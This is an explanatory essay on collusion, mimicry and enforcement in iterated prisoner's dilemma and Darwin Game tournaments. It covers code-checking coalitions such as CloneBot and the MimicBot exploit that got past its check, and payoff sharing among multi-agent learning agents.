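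This explains why Southampton's members stayed loyal, but Shalizi was asking whether the arrangement would last among separate agents. He also considered family, the closest biological equivalent to a shared designer. Sterile workers in an insect colony help relatives that carry many of the same genes, and biologists count this help toward the worker's own reproductive success, in a measure called inclusive fitness. Shalizi argued that counting help to relatives this way changes the payoffs, so the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

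Common ownership is also not enough by itself, because the owner must care much more about first place than about the other members' results. An owner who wanted the highest team total would not ask for tribute, which lowers the pair's combined score, or for hostility toward outsiders that reciprocate. In the example, the 20 members score a combined 2,881 points a round, but would score 5,940 if they all played tit-for-tat.

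*Tit for Tat*, a 2004 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same point about the real tournament. The average Southampton program apparently scored less than tit-for-tat, so the method made sense only because the winner took everything. A reader commented on the post that real-life collusion sometimes involves kickbacks, in which the winners secretly return part of their gains, and this would give separate owners a reason to take part.

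The incentive for hostility in particular depends on the ranking, since a round robin ranks each program against its opponents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a format without this incentive. The organiser divides the entrants at random into two groups, has each program play only programs in the other group, and ranks each group separately. An independent program then gains nothing by harming an opponent. If a coalition has members in both groups, a member in one could still help a leader in the other by defecting against the leader's rivals. This again requires the member's designer to care about the leader's result.

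### Whether noise makes loyalty pay

In experiments by Rogers and colleagues with 10% noise, the ordinary members of a team of five outscored every outsider (2.29 against 2.22 for the best), because they gained more from one another than they lost to the leader. This required a team of at least four. In a team of three, ordinary members scored 2.246, below Gradual's 2.298.

The team also did well as a group. A participant in the Princeton CITP discussion had said that a really impressive team would average more than if every member played tit-for-tat. The five members, including the leader, averaged 2.349, which was more than tit-for-tat scored with or without the team in the field.

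These comparisons show that membership helped a program in that field, but not that loyalty did, because a member that broke the rules would also have received its fellow members' cooperation. Testing the effect of loyalty requires comparing a loyal member with a mimic in the same team.

Rogers and colleagues did not test a mimic, but they ran the 18 rival programs without a team, and those scores can be used to estimate how one would score. A loyal member always defects against the rivals, whereas a mimic could play tit-for-tat or Gradual against them.

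| Play against the 18 rivals | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect, as a loyal member does | 2.175 | 2.278 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.647 | 2.245 |
| Gradual | 2.860 | 2.410 |

Without noise, a mimic that played tit-for-tat would gain about 0.47 points a round from the average outsider, compared with 2 points in the invented field, where every outsider reciprocated. Six of the 18 rivals ignore their opponent's moves, and defecting is the best play against all six.

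With noise, the mutant that Shalizi and the Agoraphilia post described would gain nothing by playing tit-for-tat with outsiders instead of always defecting. Tit-for-tat falls into accidental retaliation so often that it scores slightly less than constant defection. A mimic that played Gradual, however, would gain about 0.13 points from the average outsider. Since 18 of its 23 opponents are outsiders, its average score would rise by about 0.1, from 2.29 to roughly 2.39. The true gain would probably be a little smaller, because the handshake uses up 15 rounds and makes Grim defect against the mimic permanently. So always defecting against outsiders lowered a member's score only slightly in this experiment, but it wasn't the member's best option.

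Hostility probably lost members more points in the 2005 noisy league, where the outsiders included better independent programs. The strongest of them, DBSz, scored about twice as much against a program it could cooperate with as against a hostile member, and mutual defection lowers both sides' scores equally. Southampton's ordinary members also finished below tit-for-tat in that league, so even membership was no advantage there. Rogers and colleagues listed how team members might exploit one another as a subject for future work.

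### The Darwin Game of 2001

In 2001, a group of students formed a coalition of programs, each with a separate designer who wanted to win. Zvi Mowshowitz, who entered an independent program, later wrote an account of the contest. He says its numbers are his best recollections, and he never saw the other students' exact programs.

The Darwin Game was the final event of a college class on rational choice. About 30 students each described a program, and the professor coded it. Every program began with 100 copies in a pool, and the professor's system paired the copies at random. In each turn of a match, both players chose a number from 0 to 5. Each player scored its own number if the two added up to 5 or less; otherwise, neither scored. A match lasted 102 turns, though the students didn't know this beforehand. After each round of matches, a program's share of all the points became its share of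 the next pool. The game ran for 200 rounds.

Most of the strategy concerned the choice between 2 and 3. The table gives the row player's points.

| | The other plays 2 | The other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Play 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Play 3 | 3 | 0 |

This isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, because neither number is always best. Playing 3 is better against 2, but playing 2 is better against 3. Two players do best together by taking turns, averaging 2.5 each. A player that insists on 3 can also force a flexible opponent to settle for 2, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player can only lose by cooperating with an opponent that always defects.

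A student named David used the class mailing list to organise a large group. Mowshowitz describes their agreement in *The Darwin Pregame*. Members would open with 2, 0 and 2. If the opponent did the same, they would cooperate with it. Otherwise they would play 3 for the rest of the match. With enough members, they expected to wipe out everyone else and share the victory.

Two members earned 4 points each from the three turns of the handshake, compared with 7.5 each under perfect cooperation. Hostility toward outsiders lost members more points, because a member and an outsider that both kept choosing 3 earned nothing.

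David and two others submitted mimics, which gave the signal and cooperated with members but also cooperated with outsiders. After the first round, each mimic had about 130 copies, while Mowshowitz's program, a successful outsider, had about 109 and the loyal members had about 98 each. The order was the same in the field of 100 programs. However, many other outsiders in the class did worse than the loyal members.

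The loyal members then died out, slowly at first and faster as their numbers fell and they met each other less often. Some of the outsiders that had not given in to the coalition also died out, because they had earned nothing from it. Soon only the three mimics and Mowshowitz's program remained. David's mimic was the least efficient of the four and finished last among them. Mowshowitz's program was slowly shrinking when the game ended, so one of the other two mimics won. Mowshowitz had done well enough to win the class's overall prize, for which David had been his main rival.

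The other students were angry with David, but Mowshowitz thought the betrayal was predictable. A reader of *The Darwin Pregame* predicted it before Mowshowitz published the outcome, pointing out that a program could send the signal, cooperate with the coalition and defend itself normally against everyone else. Loyal members would find it hard to punish such a program without giving up their ability to cooperate with one another.

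Mowshowitz believes that with about two more loyal members, the coalition would have grown in the first round and eventually eliminated everyone who didn't send the signal. David's mimic would then have had more loyal partners in the later rounds, and Mowshowitz suspects that David may have lost the class prize because of the betrayal. The gain from internal defection was clear in one round, but over 200 rounds it also depended on how long the loyal members survived.

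He also thinks that a different signal, 2-5-2, might have saved the coalition. Two members earn nothing from the middle turn whether both play 0 or both play 5, but playing 5 also stops an outsider from scoring on that turn, which playing 0 doesn't do. The coalition would also have won if more outsiders had accepted 2 whenever a member insisted on 3. Each outsider would have earned more points by giving in, but together they would have strengthened the coalition that was trying to eliminate them.

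Another reader worked through a simplified version with three types of program: loyal coalition members, outsiders that gave in and outsiders that fought back. When members made up 28% of the starting pool, the coalition won if 31% of the pool gave in but lost if 30% did. When members made up 18%, it won if 46% gave in but lost if 45% did. Both members' shares are far below the half of the field that loyal members needed in the earlier example, because here a member could profit from an outsider's surrender. The results also show how easily three mimics could have changed the outcome in a class of 30.

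Mowshowitz guesses that if the class had played again, the students would have trusted one another too little to form a coalition by agreement alone, and would have tried to enforce its rules with rewards or penalties from outside the game. In a 2020 version of the Darwin Game, a coalition tried to keep mimics out by checking its members' code.

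## Enforcing the agreement by watching moves and by checking code

When a member defects on a fellow member, the victim can punish the defector in the same match. Suppose two members recognise each other and then play Grim. A member that defects gains T − R = 2 points in that round and loses R − P = 2 points in every later round. Defecting therefore doesn't raise its expected score as long as the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here. The threshold is the same in any match against Grim.

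Tournament matches easily meet this condition. In Axelrod's second tournament, a member could always expect about 288 more rounds, so defecting would have gained it 2 points and lost it about 576.

Knowing the length of a match makes a difference only near its end. The table gives the net result of a first defection at different points in a 200-round match, starting with round 16, the first round after a 15-move handshake.

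| Round of first defection | Later rounds | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | −366 |
| 100 | 100 | −198 |
| 198 | 2 | −2 |
| 199 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | +2 |

A program gains by defecting against a fellow member only in the last round, and the gain is 2 points on a score of about 600. If every designer programs in this defection, though, cooperation can unravel backward from the last round unless the organiser hides the length of the match.

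Noise makes punishment less accurate. Rogers and colleagues had to allow for accidental defections when their programs checked on fellow members, and a member could hide deliberate defections within that allowance. Suppose 10% of moves are flipped and the check allows defections in up to 20% of rounds. A member could then deliberately defect in one round out of eight and raise its average score against a fellow member from 2.89 to 3.08 points per round. A stricter limit would leave less room for cheating but would expel more loyal members after a run of accidental defections.

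### Why a leader can't enforce tribute

A program that defects in every round gets at least P = 1 point per round, whatever its opponent does, so the harshest punishment a leader can impose within a match is to hold a member to that score. Full tribute gives the member S = 0 points per round, so the member scores higher by defecting and being punished.

A leader could enforce a smaller tribute. If it defected in every second round and the member always cooperated, the leader would average 4 points per round and the member 1.5. If the leader responded to any refusal by defecting permanently, the member would have a reason to keep cooperating until the last few rounds. In principle, the leader could defect in up to two thirds of the rounds before the member's average fell to 1.

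Cosa Nostra's handshake happened to return some points to the Hitman, but fewer than it could earn by defecting against a hostile opponent. In an average cycle of 17 rounds, the Hitman got 5 points from its own defection and about 3 from mutual cooperation, or 0.47 points a round. If the Godfather had always used the shortest cycle, the Hitman would have got 11 points in 8 rounds, or 1.375 a round. That is more than it could earn by defecting, and the Godfather would still have averaged 3.875. But the Godfather would also have needed a harsher response to refusal than OmegaTitForTat, which let a rebellious Hitman return to mutual cooperation.

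### Why members can't enforce hostility

Sparing outsiders is harder to punish, both because the other members don't see it happen and because a punished member can still score more than a loyal one. In the earlier field of 100 programs with a leaderless coalition of 20, a mimic that lost its fellow members' cooperation would still score 259, compared with 137 for a loyal member.

The coalition treats an exposed mimic as an outsider, just as it treats a member that has left. Perfect detection would therefore deter mimicry only in a coalition large enough that members gained nothing by leaving, which in that field meant at least 51 members.

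### Keeping impostors out

The checks that the 2004 and 2005 teams built, such as Southampton's separate code word for its leader, were meant only to stop strangers from passing as members.

Slany and Kienreich were concerned with what they called a takeover, in which another program collects a Hitman's tribute. The Godfather could easily detect a false Hitman, because a real one never defected outside the handshake. A false Godfather was harder for the Hitman to detect, because an impostor that kept defecting looked just like the real one between handshakes. If the Godfather had cooperated in every tenth round, a program that cooperated at random 10% of the time would have matched a ten-round stretch about 4% of the time. With Cosa Nostra's varying intervals, the same random program would match a cycle only about 1.2% of the time.

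Slany and Kienreich also suggested lengthening the interval between handshakes each time one succeeded. An opponent that had passed several was very probably the Godfather, so the Hitman could check less often.

None of this stops a member's own designer, who knows the protocol. A member needs to inspect an opponent's program to determine how that opponent will behave towards others.

### Programs that read each other

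Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyses a game in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing its move. A program in this game can cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise.

If both designers submit this program, both programs cooperate and each scores 3. A designer who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. Neither designer gains by changing programs alone, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. The punishment doesn't depend on a future round, because the other program can respond to the change before either moves.

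Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any achievable outcome in which each designer gets at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is P, so a single match with a leader still can't support full tribute. A tournament differs because a member that refuses to give tribute can lose the cooperation of every other member.

Requiring identical code also solves the problem of enforcing hostility to outsiders, because identical programs behave the same way even in matches that the other never sees. The shared code can still assign the leader a special role. Suppose a coalition with one leader holds 60 places in a field of 100, the outsiders reciprocate cooperation, and members treat any program that fails the code check as an outsider. The table gives an ordinary member's points per round.

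| What the member does | Members watch moves | Members check code |
|---|---|---|
| Stays loyal | 214 | 214 |
| Withholds tribute | 215 | 181 at best |
| Spares outsiders | 294 | 181 |
| Leaves | 181 | 181 |

With a code check, a member has to follow all the rules or leave, and a member that leaves this coalition scores 33 points less. In a coalition of 20, the check would not help, because a loyal member scores 134 and would score 261 after leaving. Its designer would submit an independent program instead.

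### Cooperation without identical code

The rule of cooperating only with identical copies is fragile. If two programs differ by an extra space or a renamed variable, both defect, even if they behave in exactly the same way. Designers therefore have to agree on the whole text in advance. Programs written independently from the same idea would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

One way to loosen the requirement is to have each program look for a proof. The program, often called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It might seem that two FairBots would each wait for the other, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they cooperate. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a proof of X would make X true, then it can prove X itself. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

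1. If there were a proof of X, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true.
2. This follows from their code, so the formal system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove X.
4. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

The two programs do not need to share any text, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector as long as its formal system proves only true statements. But the search for a proof may take far longer than a tournament allows.

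A program can also run its opponent's program and copy the result. Two programs that do this would simulate each other forever, so each needs a small chance ε of cooperating without running anything. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates this way, and each program above it copies that choice, up to the one playing the real match. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. A program that always defects gains only in the 5% of cases where its opponent cooperates without running its code.

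Neither method checks how the opponent treats outsiders, but a coalition could extend them to do so. For instance, a member could simulate its partner against tit-for-tat and see whether it defects. But the partner might detect the simulation and behave differently, or interfere with the program running it. In a 2020 tournament, an entry called MeasureBot altered any program that simulated it carelessly, so that the program played 0 from then on and MeasureBot took all the points.

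### Why no program can recognise every collusion

A tournament organiser who wants to ban coalitions also has to work out what programs will do. Slany and Kienreich proved that it is impossible in general to tell from the code of any two programs whether they will collude. They used a simplified definition of collusion: after some number i of opening moves, one program defects for j moves while the other cooperates.

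The proof starts from Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program M, the proof constructs two players. The first runs M and, if M stops, cooperates i times and then defects j times. The second cooperates i + j times. These players show the pattern of collusion exactly when M stops. A perfect detector of collusion could therefore decide whether any program stops, so by Turing's result no such detector can exist.

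The result is less of an obstacle to organisers than it sounds, because a tournament can limit each program's running time, and an organiser can then run any two entries and look at their moves. The definition also doesn't depend on intention. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that it counts a program that always defects and one that always cooperates as colluding, even if their designers have never met. They conclude that formal methods alone can't determine what is really collusion.

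Hiding a coalition was easy in practice. For the 2004 competition, Slany and Kienreich invented a student named Constantin Ionescu, who submitted another leader and its supporter from a free email account in Romania. They added typing errors to make his message more convincing. His leader came fifth in the noise-free league of 2005, and the organisers apparently never noticed.

A coalition that checks for identical code avoids Turing's halting problem because it doesn't have to predict how other programs will behave, and comparing two texts character by character always finishes. The check rejects many harmless programs along with the dangerous ones, but a member can be sure that any program that passes will follow the same rules it does. Allowing any exception to exact matching weakens that guarantee.

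### The clones of the 2020 Darwin Game

In *The Darwin Game* (2020), LessWrong user lsusr announced a new version of the 2001 class contest. Scoring and population growth worked as before, but programs could now read their opponents' code and knew the round number. A program that met a copy of itself automatically received 2.5 points a turn.

Another user, Vanilla_cabs, pointed out that the coalition of 2001 had been unable to enforce its agreement and proposed a coalition that could. Every member would submit CloneBot, which checked that its opponent had the same code. Players would pledge in private, and Vanilla_cabs would call it off if five or fewer joined, so that no one was committed to a group too small to succeed. Otherwise Vanilla_cabs would publish the names, and everyone on the list would have to submit the program. The published list had ten names.

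Two clones cooperated by alternating 2 and 3, for the full average of 2.5 points. They needed no handshake, because each could work out from the code which of them should start with 3. Against outsiders, CloneBot was fairly accommodating in the first ten rounds and became steadily more aggressive until round 60.

The members didn't want the game to end in a tie, so the agreement expired at round 90. Each designer could write their own function, called the payload, for the rounds after that. The check did not examine what the payload did, but it required every line after the start of the payload to be indented by at least eight spaces. This was meant to keep custom code inside the payload, where it could not run early. The alphabetical order and lengths of the two payloads, together with the round number, also determined which program started with 3.

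A known end date would normally make cooperation unravel before that date. CloneBot avoided this because the check covered everything its members did before round 90. Members could plan for the breakup, but starting it early would have meant failing the check.

One player, Measure, refused to join and called the plan "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium". Measure argued that everyone would prefer that the coalition didn't exist, but that once it did, each player would do better inside it. Measure also asked how surprised the members would be if someone got past the check.

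### How the members tried to break it

At least three of the ten members set out to do so. Taleuntum told Vanilla_cabs that they wanted to join, mainly to see the code, and found a way to override part of the program from below the payload. Another member, philh, found a similar weakness. When asked whether the code was secure, philh answered, "I don't see anything I want to flag."

Vanilla_cabs had left that weakness in deliberately, to find out whom they could trust to look for others. Of the three members who saw the early code, only Lanrian reported the weakness. After Vanilla_cabs fixed it, Taleuntum gave up and submitted a loyal clone. philh tried to talk Vanilla_cabs into allowing new exceptions, but found no way to use the resulting one and also submitted a clone.

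Multicore joined late, after learning that the code would not be public, intending to betray the group. Vanilla_cabs had considered that a latecomer might be a traitor, but accepted Multicore because the coalition was close to its minimum of six and some members were expected to withdraw.

Multicore's program, MimicBot, exploited a difference between the text that CloneBot compared and the text that the computer ran. Members' files could have different kinds of line break, so CloneBot converted these to a standard form before comparing the code. The function it used also treated an obscure character, the group separator, as a line break. The Python language does not. Multicore replaced the line breaks after a comment with group separators, and the two readings came apart:

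- CloneBot's check converted the separators back into line breaks and found the standard program.
- Python read everything up to the next real line break as one long comment, which it skipped.
- The code that ran next was Multicore's own, indented by eight spaces as the check required.

Finding this took more than eight hours. A strict comparison of the original characters would have caught it, so the trick worked only because the members had relaxed the rule about identical copies to accommodate one another's files. Afterwards, members proposed comparing the code without that function or requiring each payload to fit on one line. Vanilla_cabs feared that the second rule would have led some members to submit programs that didn't work.

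MimicBot was a mimic in the sense used earlier. It cooperated with the clones until round 90, but also with outsiders that the clones attacked. Two people outside the coalition, who had no time to write their own entries, submitted a program called PasswordBot to help Multicore. PasswordBot let any opponent that opened with two 2s, including MimicBot, score 3 a turn, and played 3 against everyone else.

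### Who won, and in which run

The organiser ran the contest three times, but only the last run was official. One of the ten members submitted nothing, so the coalition had eight loyal clones and one mimic in a field of just over fifty.

| Run | What went wrong | Loyal clones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official run | Nothing reported | All died before round 90 | MimicBot won |
| First alternate timeline | The organiser wrongly disqualified one program | Died between rounds 42 and 60 | Four survivors at round 500, with MimicBot listed first |
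| Mutant Game | Bugs in the game engine | Eliminated all outsiders by round 50 | A loyal clone won |

In the official run, MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds. MimicBot (listed as EarlyBirdMimicBot) overtook it in the next 20 and was eventually the only program left, according to the organiser's concluding post on *The Darwin Game* (2020). A simple cooperative program by the player Insub came second. Mowshowitz, who had written about the 2001 contest, came third.

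A comment on rounds 21 to 500 of *The Darwin Game*, which describe the first alternate timeline, explains that MimicBot won because the clones and the outsiders wore each other down while it cooperated with both. MimicBot did not win by taking points from the clones, since the two cooperated equally. The mimic had the same advantage in the calculated field of 100 programs.

The clones would probably have struggled even without the betrayal. They began with about 15% of the field, and Multicore noted in *The Darwin Game Rounds 10 to 20* that, without a critical mass, hostility would hurt them more than their opponents. After the official run, Multicore asked who would have won without MimicBot, but nobody had tested it. The two PasswordBots also make it hard to say how much of the victory came from the betrayal.

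A mimic's advantage should disappear once no outsiders remain, and two other runs fit this prediction. Before the contest, Taleuntum simulated a small field of eight programs, half of them clones or the mimic, and MimicBot ended up with about the same population as two loyal clones. In the Mutant Game, the clones eliminated every outsider, MimicBot died in round 243, and Taleuntum's clone won, according to the organiser's account in *The Mutant Game* (2020).

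That second result depended on an unusual bug, which made each program see its own last move instead of its opponent's. Programs that relied on their opponents' moves could no longer coordinate properly. The clones had already decided from the code which of them would play 3 and which would play 2, and with the bug they kept repeating those numbers. They made up more than half of the pool by round 10.

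The organiser also discovered a secret agreement inside the coalition through the Mutant Game. One clone's population grew suspiciously after some of the others died. Its payload contained a line from *The Matrix*, and another clone contained the reply. After round 90, each would search the other's code for the matching line and keep cooperating if it was there. Vanilla_cabs had known about the pact and kept it secret. The pact broke no rule, because members could do as they liked in the payload. The test of internal stability, which covers only one member changing at a time, would not have caught it.

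In round 150, one partner was to play 0 throughout its matches with the other, which would play 5. At least one of them died before then in every run, so the transfer never took place. Unlike tribute in the prisoner's dilemma, it would not have lowered their combined score, because 5 and 0 have the same sum as 3 and 2.

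## How sharing payoffs changes the incentive to defect

Punishing defectors and checking their code both work by withdrawing the other members' cooperation. Payoff sharing works on the points themselves. The designers agree to put a fraction s of their programs' points into a pool and divide it equally among the m members. A designer whose program scored x points, in a coalition that scored X points altogether, receives

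(1 − s)x + sX/m.

If s is 0, every designer keeps their own points. If s is 1, they all receive the same amount. Suppose a member breaks a rule, which adds g points to its own score and G points to the coalition's total. Its designer gains

(1 − s)g + sG/m.

When g is positive, sharing can deter the member only if G is negative, which means that its fellow members lose more than it gains.

### The sharing rate that removes each temptation

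The table applies this formula to a single round with the usual payoffs.

| What the member does | Own points | Coalition's total | Stops paying when s exceeds | 2 members | 5 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a cooperating fellow member | +2 | −1 | 2m/(2m + 1) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Withholds tribute, and the leader keeps defecting | +1 | −3 | m/(m + 3) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
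| Withholds tribute, and the leader begins to cooperate | +3 | +1 | Never | – | – | – |
| Spares an outsider that reciprocates | +2 | +2 | Never | – | – | – |

With other payoffs, a member no longer gains by exploiting a fellow member when s exceeds m(T − R)/[m(T − R) + (2R − T − S)]. It no longer gains by withholding tribute from a leader that keeps defecting when s exceeds m(P − S)/[m(P − S) + (T + S − 2P)].

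Exploitation is hard to deter because it lowers the coalition's total by only 1 point, and the exploiter's designer bears only 1/m of that loss through the pool. Refusing tribute lowers the total by 3 points, since the leader loses 4 and the member gains 1. But if the refusal leads to mutual cooperation, as it could with Cosa Nostra's Godfather, the total rises and sharing gives the member no reason to continue the tribute.

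Sharing can't deter a member from cooperating with outsiders either, though it makes the member's gain much smaller. In the earlier field of 100 programs, a mimic in a leaderless coalition of 20 gained 160 points a round by cooperating with outsiders. With full sharing, each of the 20 designers would get 8 of those points, so the other 19 would have no reason to object.

The pool also does not stop members from leaving that coalition. Loyal members all score 137, so each gets back exactly what it contributed, while a member that left would score 259.

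*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates similar thresholds for games with any number of players. It expresses each threshold as the largest share of its own reward that a player can keep, with the rest going to the others. In those terms, a member of a coalition of two can keep up to 60% of its points before exploiting its partner becomes worthwhile. The figure is 27% in a coalition of five and 7% in a coalition of twenty. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5, and members of the same three coalitions could keep 75%, 43% and 14%.

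Unlike punishment, enough sharing makes cooperation the better choice in every round of a match of known length, including the last. Willis and colleagues point out that the threshold for such a match is the same as for a single round. Sharing also doesn't require the victim to notice a defection during the match.

Sharing payoffs requires the designers to hand over points afterwards. Willis and colleagues assume that players can commit to this, for example through a legal contract or code that makes the transfers automatically. Without such a commitment, a designer could exploit the others and then refuse to share the points.

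### Paying the partner instead of the pool

An equal division among 20 members is inefficient because most of the payoff goes to members the defection didn't affect. Willis and colleagues show how much this matters with two three-player games. In one, a cooperator gives 1.5 points to each of the other two players. In the other, the players form a circle and a cooperator gives 3 points to the next player only. A defector keeps 1 point in both games. If all players share equally with each other, they can keep at most 60% of their rewards in either game. But in the circle, if each player shared only with the one whose cooperation it depends on, it could keep 75%, however large the circle grew.

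A coalition in a round robin could use the same idea, because a member chooses its moves separately in each match. When two members play each other, each could pass a fraction of its points from that match to the other. Exploiting the other would no longer raise a member's score once that fraction exceeded 40%, however large the coalition. An equal pool among 20 members would have to take almost 98% of everyone's points to remove the same incentive.

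Tribute works in a similar way. If the leader returns a quarter of what it earns from each match to the member it played, the member gets 1.25 points a round whether or not it pays tribute, so any larger share gives it a reason to pay tribute. The leader would still keep up to 3.75 points a round, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. If the leader instead gave each member a fixed fraction of its total score, that fraction would also have to be at least a quarter. The leader could then share with at most four members, and sharing with four would leave it with nothing.

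### Sharing points and sharing a prize

These transfers can create an incentive for a coalition member to give tribute, but tribute is still not a good way to earn points because it lowers the pair's combined score.

If the coalition of 20 in a field of 100 is instead at peace with outsiders, with 19 members giving tribute to one leader, it averages 296.05 points per member and every outsider scores 297. Even with full sharing, a designer would gain 0.95 points by leaving. With less sharing, the ordinary members would receive less than 296.05 and gain more by leaving, so no value of s makes the arrangement worthwhile for designers who only want points.

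A shared prize for first place can give separate designers a reason to attack outsiders, which shared points can't do. Suppose the winner receives V, and the m designers agree to divide it equally whichever member wins. Anything a member does to raise the coalition's chance of winning by Δ, including attacking outsiders, is then worth VΔ/m to its designer. Designers can also settle the payments after the tournament, so sharing the prize doesn't affect anyone's place in the table.

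However, one member's loyalty may not affect who wins. In the field with a hostile coalition of 20, the leader scores 335 and each outsider scores 259, a lead of 76 points. A member that withholds tribute reduces the lead by 4, and one that spares outsiders reduces it by 2. The leader still wins, so either member would get its share of the prize and keep the extra points. But if every designer reasoned this way, the lead would disappear.

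Random errors make a coalition less certain to win without a particular member, but each member of a large coalition still adds little to its chance of winning. In Southampton's experiments with 10% noise, adding a third member to a team of two raised its chance of finishing first from 48% to 86%. If the designers split the prize equally, that increase is worth about 13% of the prize to each of them. Adding a fifth member to a team of four raised the chance from 92% to 96%, which is worth less than 1% of the prize to each designer. These figures are only a rough guide to the value of loyalty, because they compare teams of different sizes rather than loyal and disloyal members.

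The agreement also has to cover every member that might win. In the same field of 100, a member that opens as the leader scores 333 and lowers the real leader's score to 333 as well. If the designers had promised to share only the real leader's winnings, the impostor's designer could claim half of the prize without sharing it.

### What learning agents do when they share rewards

The thresholds assume that designers work out the best choice. Several researchers have instead used learning agents, which are programs that start with little built-in strategy and adjust their behaviour to increase a reward. The researcher chooses whether to reward an agent with its own score or a share of its group's score.

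Belonging to a group shouldn't by itself change the incentive to defect. Levando (2017), in *Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game*, analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players can choose to form a coalition. Forming one doesn't change the payoffs, and the players defect in every equilibrium, whether they are together or apart. When he adds a small bonus for being together, they form the coalition but still defect.

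Schmid, Kölle and Matheis (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, tested sharing with two learning agents in the iterated game. Their payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, with 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim. They compared three versions:

- When each agent kept its own reward, both learned to defect, for a combined −4.
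- When the agents always received the average of their rewards, both learned to cooperate, for a combined −2.
- When each agent could choose in every round whether to share, both learned to defect again, because defecting without sharing was always the best choice.

The formula predicts the first two results, since the threshold for these payoffs is two thirds and the experiments used rates of 0 and 1. In the third, the agents could have escaped the dilemma by sharing but didn't, which suggests that leaving sharing voluntary may not prevent defection in a coalition.

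In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided 30 agents into equal teams whose members shared all their rewards, and varied the number of teams from one to thirty. In each of a million episodes, the agents played single rounds against randomly chosen opponents. An agent could see which team its opponent belonged to, but not which member it was. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point, and its opponent gained 2, 5 or 10.

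With five teams of six, the agents quickly learned to cooperate with their teammates. They defected against outsiders when cooperation gave the opponent 2 points, but learned to cooperate with them too when it gave 5. When it gave 5 or 10, the agents earned about as much under every division into teams of at least two as they did in a single team of 30.

Radke and colleagues consider this surprising because, by their calculation, most of these agents had a reason to defect. If c is the cost of cooperating and b the benefit, an agent does better on average by cooperating only when its chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c). With five teams, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the chance is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.33.

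This calculation overstates the temptation to defect. It divides the proceeds of a match between two teammates, but it counts the full cost of cooperating with an outsider against the agent, even though the team shares that cost too. If the team shares both, the threshold is c/b, which is exactly 0.2 here, so an agent that couldn't tell teammates from outsiders would have been indifferent.

But the agents could tell teammates from outsiders, and cooperating with a known outsider lost the team a point and gained it nothing in that round. Something else must have sustained this cooperation, and Radke and colleagues suggest a parallel with reciprocity between human groups. Sharing payoffs stopped agents from exploiting their teammates but didn't always make them hostile to outsiders, whereas in the tournaments cooperation within a coalition went together with hostility to everyone else.

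### Whether equal shares weaken effort

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating takes no more work than defecting, but in most joint projects it does. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that if a team divides everything it produces among its members, and nobody can observe how hard each one works, they will work less than would be best for all of them. This is because each member does all of its own work but receives only part of what that work produces.

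Suppose an effort of e adds e to the team's output and subtracts e²/2 from the member's own payoff. The team does best if everyone chooses an effort of 1. In a team of m that shares output equally, each member chooses 1/m, which is 5% of the best level when m is 20. If members share only a fraction s of their output, each chooses 1 − s + s/m. At the sharing rate needed to stop exploitation in a coalition of 20, this is only 7% of the best level.

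In a tournament, the designer makes most of the effort. Writing a routine that plays well against unfamiliar opponents takes time, and under full sharing the designer gets only a twentieth of the points the routine earns. The objection is weaker for a coalition of identical programs, since one person can write the code for all of them.

A learning agent that receives the whole group's reward may learn to do nothing useful, because it can't easily tell how much its own actions contributed. Researchers call such agents "lazy."

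The game Cleanup tests this more directly than the prisoner's dilemma. Agents collect apples for 1 point each, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and cleaning it earns no points. Radke and colleagues ran it eight times for each way of dividing six agents into teams. The table gives the most common division of labour.

| How the agents shared rewards | Mostly cleaned | Mostly picked apples | Result |
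|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 5 | Very few apples |
| In three teams of two | 2 | 4 | Highest reward, with some inequality |
| In two teams of three | 2 | 4 | Highest reward, more equal |
| All six together | 4 | 2 | Less than either division into teams |

The agents that shared everything did enough work but divided it badly, with too many cleaning and too few picking apples. With three teams of two, there were only two cleaners, so one team collected apples and left all the cleaning to the others. Sharing had removed free riding within teams, but free riding between teams remained.

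Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the smallest amount of payoff sharing that would produce full cooperation. They first trained seven agents without sharing, so that the agents learned selfish habits, and then increased the sharing in steps. They used Commons Harvest, in which apples grow back only if the agents leave some on the trees, and a version of Cleanup.

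In Commons Harvest, the group's average reward was 295 when agents kept a third of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. This is equivalent to raising their contributions to an equally shared pool from 78% to 82%. In the cleaning game, the average reward was highest when agents kept 25%, equivalent to contributing about 88%. One agent there did nothing but clean, and its reward came entirely from its share of what the others picked.

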